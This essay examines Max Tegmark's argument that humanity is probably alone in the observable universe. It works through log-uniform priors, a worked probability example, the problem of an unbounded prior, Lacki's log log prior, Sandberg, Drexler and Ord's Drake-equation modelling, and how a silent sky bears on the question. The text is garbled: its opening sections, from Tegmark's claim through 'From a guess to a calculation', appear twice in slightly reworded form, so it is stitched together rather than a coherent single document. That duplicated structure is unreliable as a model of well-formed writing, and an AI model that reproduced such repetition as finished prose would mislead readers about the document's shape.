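# Tegmark's argument that we are probably alone in our universe

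## What Tegmark claims and how the calculation works

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on cosmology for about twenty-five years before turning to artificial intelligence research. He argues that humanity is probably the only technological civilization in the observable universe, a claim he makes in two popular books, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) and *Life 3.0* (2017), and in several talks and interviews. In this debate, a technological civilization is life that builds telescopes and computers. His claim is compatible with other life, such as bacteria or dinosaurs, existing on any number of other planets.

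The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, so if civilizations arise often, some have had a huge head start on us. Some writers explain this absence of any sign, the Fermi observation, by supposing that the others exist but keep quiet or stay at home. Tegmark thinks the nearest one is probably so far away that its light has not reached us.

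Tegmark knows that few people agree with him. In *Max Tegmark*, a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that when he asks lecture audiences whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, almost everyone raises a hand. The usual reason they give is that there are so many galaxies.

### What "alone" covers

The observable universe is the sphere of space from which light has had time to reach us in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. Its radius is about 46 billion light-years, rather than 13.8 billion, because space kept expanding while the light travelled. Tegmark gives distances in metres. A light-year is about 10¹⁶ metres (a 1 followed by sixteen zeros). The disc of our galaxy is about 10²¹ metres across, and the edge of the observable universe is 4.4 × 10²⁶ metres away, which Tegmark rounds to 10²⁶ and others round to 10²⁷.

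Tegmark uses "our Universe" to mean only this sphere, not everything that exists. Cosmologists generally think that galaxies continue beyond its edge much as they do here, perhaps without end. In an early statement of his view, *We're Not Insignificant After All* (2007), Tegmark wrote that there are probably more such regions, "perhaps infinitely many". In the 2021 conversation, the second of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* episodes, he added that if space is infinite, life elsewhere is practically guaranteed, because with infinitely many independent tries, anything that has a fixed chance above zero of happening will happen again somewhere. In an article on parallel universes for Scientific American, he estimated that one would have to go about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁸ metres before whole regions like ours must repeat.

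So Tegmark can consistently hold that we are alone in the observable universe and that space as a whole contains infinitely many civilizations. The others would all be too far away for any signal from them to have reached us yet.

A smaller sphere, the reachable region, also matters. It is the part of space that a civilization leaving Earth could ever get to. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light to catch. The reachable region is about 16 billion light-years in radius today and holds less than a twentieth of the observable universe's volume. It lies inside the observable universe, so if we are alone in the larger sphere, we are also alone in the smaller one. But we could be alone in the reachable region and still not be alone in the observable universe, since there could be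 someone we might one day see but could never visit. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* quotes a passage in which Tegmark applies the same limit to other civilizations, saying that if they start too far apart, dark energy (the unknown cause of the acceleration) keeps them from ever meeting or learning of each other.

### From a guess to a calculation

Tegmark made the claim in a 2007 essay for the website Edge, which had asked a number of thinkers what they were optimistic about. He called it his "personal guess" and offered no calculation. Starting from Fermi's question, he reasoned that if advanced civilizations had evolved in many of the older solar systems, some would be far ahead of us, and he did not believe that every one of them would choose to keep a low profile.

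That reasoning works best for our own neighbourhood. Tegmark conceded in the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation that a planet like ours in a galaxy five billion light-years away would be invisible to us. Silence nearby is weak evidence about places so remote. The 2014 book offers a way to draw conclusions about the rest of the observable universe. Tegmark explained in a comment on *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014), a Centauri Dreams blog post that discussed the book, that he had now made a quantitative estimate that takes the size of the observable universe into account.

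In the same comment, Tegmark stressed that we do not know whether we are alone, and that the most reasonable scientific view for now is agnosticism. This is slightly at odds with a calculation that concludes we are probably alone. I wouldn't make much of this, though, because he was answering people who take the existence of aliens for granted, and a calculation that starts from ignorance can be a fair reply to them without settling the question.

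## What Tegmark claims and how the calculation works

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on cosmology for about twenty-five years before turning to artificial intelligence research. In two popular books, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) and *Life 3.0* (2017), and in several talks and interviews, he argues that humanity is probably the only technological civilization in the observable universe. In this debate, a technological civilization is life that has learned to build telescopes and computers. His claim is compatible with bacteria, or animals such as dinosaurs, living on any number of other planets.

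The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, so if civilizations arise often, some of them have had a huge head start on us. The absence of any sign is called the Fermi observation. Some writers explain it by supposing that other civilizations exist but keep quiet or stay at home. Tegmark thinks the nearest one is probably so far away that its light has not reached us.

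Tegmark knows that few people agree with him. In a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that when he asks lecture audiences whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, almost everyone raises a hand. The usual reason they give is that there are so many galaxies.

### What "alone" covers

The observable universe is the sphere of space from which light has had time to reach us in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. Its radius is about 46 billion light-years, rather than 13.8 billion, because space kept expanding while the light travelled. Tegmark works in metres, and a light-year is about 10¹⁶ metres (a 1 followed by sixteen zeros). The disc of our galaxy is about 10²¹ metres across, and the edge of the observable universe is 4.4 × 10²⁶ metres away, which Tegmark rounds to 10²⁶ and others round to 10²⁷.

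Tegmark uses "our Universe" to mean this sphere, not everything that exists. Cosmologists generally think that galaxies continue beyond it much as they do here, perhaps without end. In an early statement of his view, *We're Not Insignificant After All* (2007), Tegmark wrote that there are probably more such regions, "perhaps infinitely many". In the 2021 conversation, his second on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that if space is infinite, life elsewhere is practically guaranteed. With infinitely many independent tries, anything that has a fixed chance above zero will happen again somewhere. In a Scientific American article on parallel universes, Tegmark estimated that one would have to go about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁸ metres before whole regions like ours must repeat.

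So Tegmark can consistently hold that we are alone in the observable universe and that space as a whole contains infinitely many civilizations. No signal from the others could have reached us yet.

The reachable region is a smaller sphere, containing the parts of space that a civilization leaving Earth could ever get to. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for any ship to catch, even at almost the speed of light. The reachable region is about 16 billion light-years in radius today and holds less than a twentieth of the observable universe's volume. It lies inside the observable universe, so if we are alone in the observable universe, we are also alone in the reachable region. But if we are alone only in the reachable region, there could still be a civilization beyond it that we might one day see but could never visit. SuperSummary's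 study guide to *Life 3.0* quotes a passage in which Tegmark applies the same limit to other civilizations. If they start too far apart, dark energy (the unknown cause of the acceleration) keeps them from ever meeting or learning of each other.

### From a guess to a calculation

In a 2007 essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they were optimistic about, Tegmark called the claim that we are probably alone in our universe his "personal guess". He offered no calculation and based the claim on Fermi's question. He reasoned that if advanced civilizations had evolved in many of the older solar systems, some would be far ahead of us, and he did not believe that all of them would choose to stay hidden.

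That reasoning works best for nearby space. Tegmark conceded in the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation that we could easily miss a planet like ours in a galaxy five billion light-years away. Silence in our neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence about places so remote. The 2014 book offers a way to extend the argument to the edge of the observable universe. In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014), a blog post that mentioned the book, Tegmark explained that he had now made a quantitative estimate that takes the size of the observable universe into account.

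In the same comment he stressed that we do not know whether we are alone, and that the most reasonable scientific view for now is to be agnostic. This is slightly at odds with his calculation, which concludes that we are probably alone. But he was addressing people who take the existence of aliens for granted and so excuse our recklessness on this planet, and agnosticism is enough to counter their argument.

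*Life 3.0* repeats the conclusion in its sixth chapter, on the far future of life, and refers readers to the earlier book for the details. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from *Life 3.0* published in *Discover* magazine, Tegmark writes that we don't yet know whether we are the only stargazers in our cosmos. SuperSummary therefore overstates his view when it reports that he considers contact with another civilization impossible. Tegmark has kept returning to the subject since, including for about twelve minutes near the start of his third Lex Fridman Podcast conversation, in 2023.

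In 2021 Tegmark also distinguished the claim that we are probably alone from his view that civilizations pass very quickly through our own stage, between inventing telescopes and settling space. He would bet at least ten to one that Earth is typical in this respect. Either claim could be true without the other, and he regards the one about being alone as much more controversial.

### The calculation, step by step

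Let p be the chance that a given suitable planet produces a technological civilization. Nobody knows p, and Tegmark starts from the premise that we don't know even its order of magnitude, or nearest power of ten. For all we know, p could be around 10⁻² (one in a hundred), 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁶⁰.

Tegmark represents this ignorance by giving every power of ten the same probability, so p is as likely to lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ as between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴¹. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. A prior is the probability assigned to each possibility before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability assigned afterwards.

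Spreading the probability evenly over p itself would put 90% of it on values above one in ten, which assumes from the start that civilizations are common. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, by the astronomer Brian Lacki (2016), gives the clearest outside account of the 2014 calculation. Lacki calls the logarithmic choice reasonable for a quantity that might vary over many orders of magnitude, because it favours no particular scale.

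The next step converts p into a distance. Suppose that each cubic metre of space contains, on average, n suitable planets (a minuscule number). It then contains np civilizations, so each civilization has an average volume of 1/(np) to itself. A cube of that volume has sides of length

d = (np)^(−1/3)

and this is roughly the distance from one civilization to the next. Taking logarithms gives

log d = −⅓ log n − ⅓ log p.

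The density n is fixed, so the first term is a constant. Whenever p falls by a factor of a thousand, d grows by a factor of ten. So if every power of ten is equally likely for p, every power of ten is also equally likely for the distance d.

If p were 10⁻¹², the 10²¹ suitable planets in the observable universe would host a billion civilizations, about 75 million light-years apart. If p were 10⁻¹⁵, there would be a million civilizations, about 750 million light-years apart. If p were 10⁻²¹, the spacing would be about 7 × 10²⁶ metres, which is more than the distance to the edge of the observable universe.

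According to Lacki, the book works mainly with the distance and gives the equal odds for p as the motivation. Lacki would rather do the whole calculation in p, because p is more basic and the cube-root rule fails if space is slightly curved. The choice makes little difference to the argument, which depends only on whether the neighbour is inside the observable universe.

Tegmark holds that a civilization within about 10²¹ meters, roughly the distance to the edge of our galaxy, would have reached us by now, or that we would have spotted its engineering projects. He therefore rules out all distances up to that point. In terms of p, according to Lacki, the book rules out values between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. The edge of the observable universe is about 10²⁶ meters away, or 10²⁷ with the other rounding, so only about five powers of ten lie between the edge of the galaxy and the edge of the observable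 universe. The possible distances continue beyond that to 10³⁰, 10⁴⁰, 10⁵⁰ meters and more, with no stated upper limit.

For us not to be alone in the observable universe, the nearest other civilization would have to be at one of those few distances, far enough away for us to have missed it but near enough for its light to have reached us. Tegmark sees no reason to expect this.

### A worked example

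Because the scale has no limit at one end, we can't attach a percentage to the conclusion without a further assumption. For illustration, suppose p lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, with a 1% chance of falling within each of the hundred powers of ten. Suppose also that our galaxy contains 10⁹ suitable planets and the observable universe contains 10²¹. The first figure matches Tegmark's 2018 statement that the Milky Way has over a billion Earth-like planets, and the second is the rough count of rocky planets that Lacki uses.

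We should expect other civilizations in the observable universe if p is above 10⁻²¹, because 10²¹ planets multiplied by 10⁻²¹ gives one. If p is lower, we are probably alone. Of the hundred powers of ten, 79 lie below 10⁻²¹, so the probability that we are alone is 79% before we look at the sky.

If p were above 10⁻⁹, our galaxy should contain at least one other civilization, and Tegmark assumes we would have noticed it. We haven't, so we can rule out the top nine powers of ten. The remaining 91 are still equally likely, and 79 of them mean that we are alone. The probability that we are alone therefore rises to 79/91, or 87%.

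| Value of p | Where the nearest neighbour would be | Before the Fermi observation | After it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10⁻⁹ | in our galaxy | 9% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²¹ | in another galaxy, inside the observable universe | 12% | 13% |
| 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | beyond the observable universe | 79% | 87% |

In this example, the prior alone gives a 79% probability that we are alone, and the lack of any detected alien civilization raises it to only 87%. Lacki makes the same point about the book's version, noting that a prior like this may put so little probability on near neighbours that ruling them out hardly changes the result.

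The example treats 10⁻²¹ as a sharp boundary, but the chance that we are alone changes gradually around it. If p were exactly 10⁻²¹, there would be one other civilization on average and a 37% chance of none. At 10⁻²⁰ there would almost certainly be at least one, and at 10⁻²² the chance of none is about 90%. Replacing the sharp boundary with this gradual change lowers the 79% by only a quarter of a percentage point.

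Shifting the distances makes little difference either. The middle row of the table covers twelve powers of ten in p. By the cube-root rule, that corresponds to four powers of ten in distance, but the ruler covered five. They differ because the rule treats planets as evenly spread, while real planets are in galaxies separated by a great deal of empty space.

A larger discrepancy comes from Tegmark himself. In the 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation, he put the near limit at about 10¹⁶ metres, or one light-year, which is short of the nearest star. That makes the window ten marks wide. If the ruler ended at mark 53, about where the nearest neighbour would be if p were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then 27 of the 37 marks from 16 onwards (73%) would still lie beyond the edge of our universe. The figure is 84% when starting from the edge of the galaxy.

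The reachable region contains fewer planets, so the probability that we are alone in it, before considering any observations of the sky, is about 80% instead of 79%.

The result does depend on the floor, the smallest value of p that the prior allows. The floor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ used here is arbitrary. Tegmark sets no floor, which one reader criticized in a comment on *Tegmark's talk at Oxford*.

### Why the number of galaxies does not settle it

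The people who raise their hands in Tegmark's lectures can point to the large number of planets. The observable universe contains more than a hundred billion galaxies. Tegmark wrote in Scientific American that astronomers suspect it has at least 10²⁰ habitable planets, and Lacki uses an estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁰ rocky planets in the part of space and time from which light could have reached us.

The expected number of other civilizations is the number of planets multiplied by p, the probability that a given planet produces one. Even with a very large number of planets, the result is unknown if p is unknown. Lacki describes how optimists argue that billions of other societies have evolved even if the odds on each planet are one in a trillion. The arithmetic is right, but p could be far smaller than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If p is 10⁻³⁰, the same planets give an expected number of about one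 billionth, which means there is about one chance in a billion that the observable universe holds even one civilization besides ours.

p could be that small without any exotic assumption. Lacki assumes for simplicity that intelligent life needs a number of independent conditions, each with a probability of one half. Ten such conditions would bring p down to about one in a thousand. Seventy would bring it to about 10⁻²¹, where the observable universe is no longer large enough to make other intelligent life likely, and a hundred would bring it to about 10⁻³⁰. No biologist has a list of seventy such conditions, but nobody has shown that the true list is short either.

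The number of planets has little effect on the result in the worked example. If astronomers had missed 99.9% of the suitable planets, and there were a thousand times more of them everywhere, the boundary would move from 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻²⁴ and the prior probability of being alone would fall from 79% to 76%. The probability after the Fermi observation would be 86% instead of 87%, because silence from a galaxy with a thousand times more planets is stronger evidence that civilizations rarely arise on them.

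Progress in astronomy has so far been of this limited kind. When the astronomer Frank Drake wrote the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy as a product of several factors, now called the Drake equation, nobody knew how common planets were. Astronomers have since found that Earth-like planets are plentiful, as Tegmark pointed out in the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation. The biological factors, which make up p, are still unknown. Lacki estimates that there are about 10²¹ rocky planets, to within roughly a factor of ten, but finds no well-motivated estimate of p.

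## Whether equal odds for every order of magnitude are a fair starting point

In the worked example, the prior alone gave a 79% probability that we are alone, and seeing no sign of other civilizations raised it by only eight percentage points, so Tegmark's conclusion rests mostly on the prior. Statisticians have good reasons for giving every power of ten the same probability when they know nothing about a quantity's size, but no comparable reason for ending the range at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or anywhere else. Where the range ends largely determines the result.

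### Why the choice is standard

Suppose one astronomer asks how often civilizations arise per planet, and another asks how often they arise per planetary system. If each system has ten planets, the second rate is ten times the first. Both astronomers are equally ignorant, so the choice of unit shouldn't affect what they believe. Under a log-uniform prior it doesn't, because multiplying by ten only moves each value up one power of ten, and every power of ten has the same probability. If each astronomer instead spread the probability evenly over their own rate from 0 to 1, the one who counts systems would think a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 per planet ten times as likely as the one who counts planets would.

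Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, give a biological reason against an even spread over the probability that life arises on a given planet. Life might have required one particular long molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to assemble by chance, and the probability of that could easily be below 10⁻⁵⁰. An even spread gives all values that low a combined weight of 10⁻⁵⁰, which amounts to dismissing them without evidence.

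People who search for alien signals also use the log-uniform prior. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025) describes a search of seven targets with the Chinese radio telescope FAST. The team chose this prior for the fraction of stars with a transmitter because nobody knows the fraction's scale. They detected no signals and concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.98% of such stars have a transmitter above a certain power. Without this prior, finding no signals from seven targets would exclude only fractions above about 35%, so the tighter limit comes mostly from the prior.

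The prior is also less neutral than it looks when p is the product of several unknowns. Verendel and Häggström treat p as the chance of primitive life multiplied by the chance that primitive life leads to a technological civilization, and they give each part its own log-uniform prior down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The product no longer has equal odds for every power of ten, because more combinations of the two parts give middling values than extreme ones. Only about 2% of the probability then lies above 10⁻²¹, compared with 21% in the worked example. Two people with the same knowledge of biology would therefore start out 98% or 79% sure that we are alone, depending on whether they divide the path to civilization into two unknown steps or treat it as one.

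### The missing floor

Tegmark sets no lower limit on p, but probabilities have to add up to one. If infinitely many powers of ten each get the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. Statisticians sometimes use such "improper" priors anyway, because the data often rule out both extremes and leave a finite range. But the Fermi observation rules out only high values of p, so an infinite range of low values remains. Verendel and Häggström had this problem when they adopted Tegmark's prior, so they cut it off at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, "somewhat arbitrarily" by their own account.

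The table below shows the worked example with different floors. It assumes we have already ruled out other civilizations in our galaxy, and therefore all values of p above 10⁻⁹.

| Floor | Powers of ten still possible | Those that leave us alone | Probability that we are alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| 10⁻³³ | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 91 | 79 | 87% |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 191 | 179 | 94% |

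The values of p that would put our nearest neighbours in another galaxy span twelve powers of ten. With equal odds for each power, we are "probably alone" only if the prior extends at least twelve more powers below 10⁻²¹. Values that low aren't outlandish, since about 110 independent conditions, each with even odds, would bring p down to 10⁻³³. But extending the prior that far is a claim about biology, and Tegmark's ignorance about p doesn't justify it.

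One commenter on Tegmark's Oxford talk noted that the distance between civilizations has a natural minimum, roughly the size of a planet, and thought it fairer to impose a maximum as well, perhaps at the edge of the observable universe. But this maximum assumes that the nearest civilization is inside the observable universe, which makes the probability that we are alone zero before anyone has looked at the sky. The chemistry of a planet does not depend on how far light has travelled since the Big Bang. The edge also moves outward with time, so astronomers applying the same rule billions of years ago would have needed a higher minimum for p.

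Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, try to derive a lower limit on p from the fact that we exist. They discard any model in which the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below 0.051, because at that value the chance of getting at least one is only 5%. With 10²¹ suitable planets, the lower limit is about p = 5 × 10⁻²³, little more than one power of ten below the boundary for being alone. Applying this limit to the worked example would reduce the probability that we are alone from 87% to about 10%.

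Such a floor depends on the assumption that civilizations had to arise within the observable universe for anyone to be here asking. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reject it because space seems to extend much further. Most regions the size of ours could be empty, and we would necessarily find ourselves in one that isn't. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate that our existence supports only values of p above about 1/N, where N is the number of suitable sites in the universe. If all of space contains 10¹⁰⁰ such sites, that limit is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and if space is infinite there is no limit. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed.

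### Lacki's alternative

Lacki first considers a lower limit on p taken from physics. The observable universe has a finite number of possible configurations, at most about e to the power 3 × 10¹²², so p could plausibly be as low as one divided by that number. The base-ten logarithm of p could then be as low as about −10¹²². With a log-uniform prior over that range, the probability that anyone else exists in the observable universe is about 10⁻¹²².

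No realistic evidence could overturn this, because the chance of fraud, a faulty instrument or a hallucination would be far greater than one in 10¹²² whatever astronomers reported. Lacki works through a case with a somewhat higher floor, in which a survey of ten billion planets reports that one has hosted intelligent life. Even if the survey had only a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of a glitch, someone with the log-uniform prior would put the probability that the report was right at about 10⁻¹⁰. The prior is meant to express complete ignorance, but it makes anyone who adopts it nearly certain that we are alone.

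In *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, Kipping (2026) found a milder version of the problem in planned searches for life. If astronomers stay open-minded about both how common life is and how often lifeless processes produce similar signs, they would need to examine at least about 10,000 planets before strong evidence for life was possible. One planned space telescope would examine about 25. Astronomers could assume an upper limit on how often lifeless processes produce these signs, but Kipping found that the results can depend heavily on the limit they choose and that any limit is hard to justify.

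Lacki instead assumes ignorance about the number of conditions that a planet must meet for intelligent life to arise, and gives equal probability to each order of magnitude of that number. Ten to a hundred conditions are then as likely as a thousand to ten thousand. If each condition has even odds of being met, the logarithm of p is proportional to the number of conditions, so the prior spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm of p, hence the name "log log prior".

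The difference is easiest to see over a limited range. Let ln p, the natural logarithm of p, lie between −10,000 and −1, so that p lies between about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ and 0.37.

| Range of p | Log-uniform prior | Log log prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09% | 25% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.9% | 25% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 9% | 25% |
| 10⁻⁴³⁴ to 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 90% | 25% |

The log-uniform prior puts 99.5% of its probability below 10⁻²¹, where we are probably alone. Lacki's log log prior puts about 58% there. Ruling out values above 10⁻⁹ because our galaxy seems empty barely changes the 99.5% but raises the 58% to 86%. Tegmark's conclusion can still hold under Lacki's prior, but most of the support for it has to come from the apparent emptiness of our galaxy.

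Lacki still needs a floor for p, and bases the best estimate on one from genetics. The human genome has about three billion positions, each with four possible letters, so there are about e to the power 4 × 10⁹ possible sequences. If p can't be smaller than one over that number, the log log prior gives an 18% probability that others exist in the observable universe. The probability falls to 1.4% with the floor based on the configurations of the universe. It rises to 47% if only the basic shapes of proteins matter and life has had as many separate chances to begin as physics allows. Conclusive evidence that our galaxy is otherwise empty would reduce the 18% to about 4%.

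A range of 1.4% to 47% is wide, but the results from a log-uniform prior would vary by more than a hundred powers of ten over the same floors. The choice of floor can still reverse the conclusion. Lacki mentions that if intelligence depended only on a short list of bodily traits, the log log prior could give about an 84% chance that we have company, but knows of no good way to draw up the list. The assumption of many independent conditions is also a guess. Lacki points out that complex systems often reach the same outcome from almost any starting point, in which case most of the apparent conditions would be irrelevant.

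### Ranges taken from the science of life's origin

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make an argument with the same outline as Tegmark's but build the prior from scientific estimates. They criticize the habit of using a single best guess for each factor of the Drake equation, because this treats every guess as certain.

Sandberg and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate the mistake of replacing uncertain factors with their averages. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion, or an expected 100 civilizations among the galaxy's 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range,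 the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average was still 100 civilizations because a minority of draws gave very high numbers, but the median was only about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the published literature, in which dozens of calculations with the Drake equation put the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸. They picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times, so one author's low estimate of the odds of life could be combined with another's low estimate of the odds of intelligence. We were alone in the galaxy in 30% of the results and alone in the observable universe in 10%. The second figure is shaky, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 20%, and it measures only what the specialists' guesses imply when combined.

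For their main result, Sandberg and colleagues chose a range for each factor themselves. For instance, the fraction of inhabited planets that develop intelligence runs from 0.001 to 1, and the lifetime of a detectable civilization runs from 100 years to 10 billion years. They allowed a far wider range for the origin of life. Before considering any evidence from the sky, the model gives a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 38% that we are alone in the observable universe. "Alone" here means that no other civilization is detectable now, so civilizations that have died out don't count.

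They updated these figures on four versions of the Fermi observation.

| What we suppose we have observed | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of its galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
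| No interstellar settlement has ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence from nearby stars hardly matters. The 85% depends on the assumption that some civilizations would have spread through the galaxy and stayed.

Sandberg and colleagues contrast their approach with what they call Tegmark's "very abstract prior", which they say covers more than 10¹⁰⁰ orders of magnitude. Theirs covers tens or hundreds, and they give a scientific reason for each part. For the origin of life, they allow about three orders of magnitude for the time available and at least twenty for the volume of suitable chemicals. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rate of the crucial reactions, which they illustrate with a model of protein folding. If a protein had to find its shape by random search, it could need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly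 because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began. They settle on a total uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude and represent it with a bell curve over the powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50.

The result depends mostly on that spread. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they still got a 32% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. In a simplified version, suppose that the origin of life is the only obstacle, that the curve is centred on one origin of life per planet, as theirs is, and that we are alone if the rate is below 10⁻²¹. A standard deviation of 50 powers of ten then gives 34%, close to their 32%. A standard deviation of 10 gives 2%, 20 gives 15%, and 100 gives 42%. No spread can take the probability above 50%, because half of the curve always lies on the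 optimistic side of the centre.

Baak and Snoek seem to have tested this by accident. They re-ran the model and got 26% for the observable universe instead of the original 38%, and they attributed the gap to an unusually flat tail in the original. A difference in units is the more likely cause. They appear to have read the 50 as natural-logarithm units, which equal only about 22 powers of ten, and a rough calculation with that spread gives 27%. When they add a lower limit based on our own existence, the 26% falls to 2.4%.

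So the spread plays roughly the same role in Sandberg and colleagues' argument as the floor does in Tegmark's, and it too is partly a matter of judgement. Their distribution is still an improvement, because its probabilities add up to one, it leaves a large probability that others exist, and a chemist who found a reliable route from simple molecules to living cells could narrow it. The centre of the curve also favours the optimists, and Sandberg and colleagues say they chose it to make their own case harder.

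### Nearly empty or nearly full

Kipping and Lewis reach a pessimistic conclusion from the log-uniform prior by another route. They picture the cosmos as a large number of sites, such as planets, on which technological life appears and dies out at certain average rates. When births and deaths balance, the fraction of occupied sites is

F = λ / (1 + λ)

where λ is the birth rate per empty site divided by the death rate per occupied one. If λ is far below one, almost every site is empty, and if it is far above one, almost every site is full. Nobody knows λ even roughly, so they give it a log-uniform prior. Most of the probability then falls on values of F very near 0 or very near 1.

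Kipping and Lewis compare this to the physicist Edwin Jaynes's example of trying to dissolve an unknown chemical in many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, since only by coincidence would small differences between the beakers decide the result. They argue that a full cosmos conflicts with what we see and with Earth's own long history without technology. People who expect a search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) to succeed therefore need λ to fall in the narrow band between empty and full, which is the fine-tuning problem in the paper's title.

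They accept that their conclusion might not hold if civilizations are filling most of space but haven't reached us yet, or if the population is still growing. Their pessimism doesn't extend to life in general, since a cosmos full of microbes would look much like the one we observe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't apply directly to its own scenario, in which a full cosmos would contain no observers.

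The argument adds less to Tegmark's question than it seems to. It uses the same kind of prior, with the same missing lower limit, since Kipping and Lewis say outright that λ has no sensible one. "Nearly empty" also covers very different universes. If one planet in a trillion is occupied, the universe is nearly empty, yet its observable part still holds a billion civilizations. The occupied fraction must fall by another nine powers of ten to reach none at all, and the probability of it falling that far again depends on the lower limit.

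## What the silent sky and our own existence add

Tegmark rules out other civilizations in our galaxy because any with a head start of billions of years should have become obvious by now. Spreading across the galaxy would take far less time than that. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years, even if they paused at each star. The scheme Tegmark describes in the *Life 3.0* extract is faster. Lasers push a small robot ten light-years in 20 years, and the robot spends another ten years building the lasers for the next jump. The settled region therefore grows at a third of the speed of light and crosses the galaxy in about 300,000 years.

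The sky could be silent because civilizations prefer to stay at home, but only if all of them do. In the 2007 essay, Tegmark argued that natural selection works among civilizations too, so once one sends out self-replicating probes, the others can't safely ignore it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, adds that we would notice if even one of a million very different civilizations remade everything across a billion light-years.

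The strength of this point depends on how many civilizations there are. If each has a 99% chance of staying quiet, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand of them all stay quiet is about 1 in 23,000. For ten civilizations, it is 90%. A quiet galaxy is therefore strong evidence against many civilizations but weak evidence against a few. If only one civilization in a hundred expands, silence rules out values of p down to about 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻⁹, and the probability that we are alone in the worked example is 85% instead of 87%.

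The lack of signs of life in other galaxies may also be evidence. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilization able to spread among the stars could launch probes to every galaxy it could reach with modest energy. Suppose we would have noticed any civilization that arose within 460 million light-years. That region is a millionth of the observable universe's volume and holds about 10¹⁵ suitable planets, so silence would rule out values of p above 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that we are alone would then be 93%.

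### How a silent sky could mislead

Searches for signals have covered very little. Lacki notes that our own society has been detectable for about a century. If others are detectable for only a century in ten billion years, a hundred million of them would have to arise for us to expect one to be detectable now. Even the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, may be unable to detect transmissions like ours from other stars. Searches for vast engineering works cover far more stars, but nobody knows whether such works are possible. Lacki thinks a search for old probes in our Solar System could be more informative, and few people have tried one. That search would also be limited, because a large probe in high Earth orbit might last only about a million years.

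Expansion could also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that self-running machines could spread without capturing the light of whole galaxies, which is what the largest surveys look for. If so, the lack of a visible frontier would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. The paper argues for searching for faint signs and for artefacts, for instance in existing images of the Moon.

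Perhaps almost nobody travels between the stars. Lacki notes that the reasoning that makes p tiny can make starflight equally rare. If a society must survive seventy independent crises before it can travel to other stars, with even odds each time, only about one in 10²¹ will succeed. Someone who accepts a tiny p because evolution might need many lucky steps can't dismiss this possibility without further argument. But Lacki also gives reasons to doubt it. Unlike evolution, societies have goals and can anticipate problems, and one solution may resolve several crises that share a cause.

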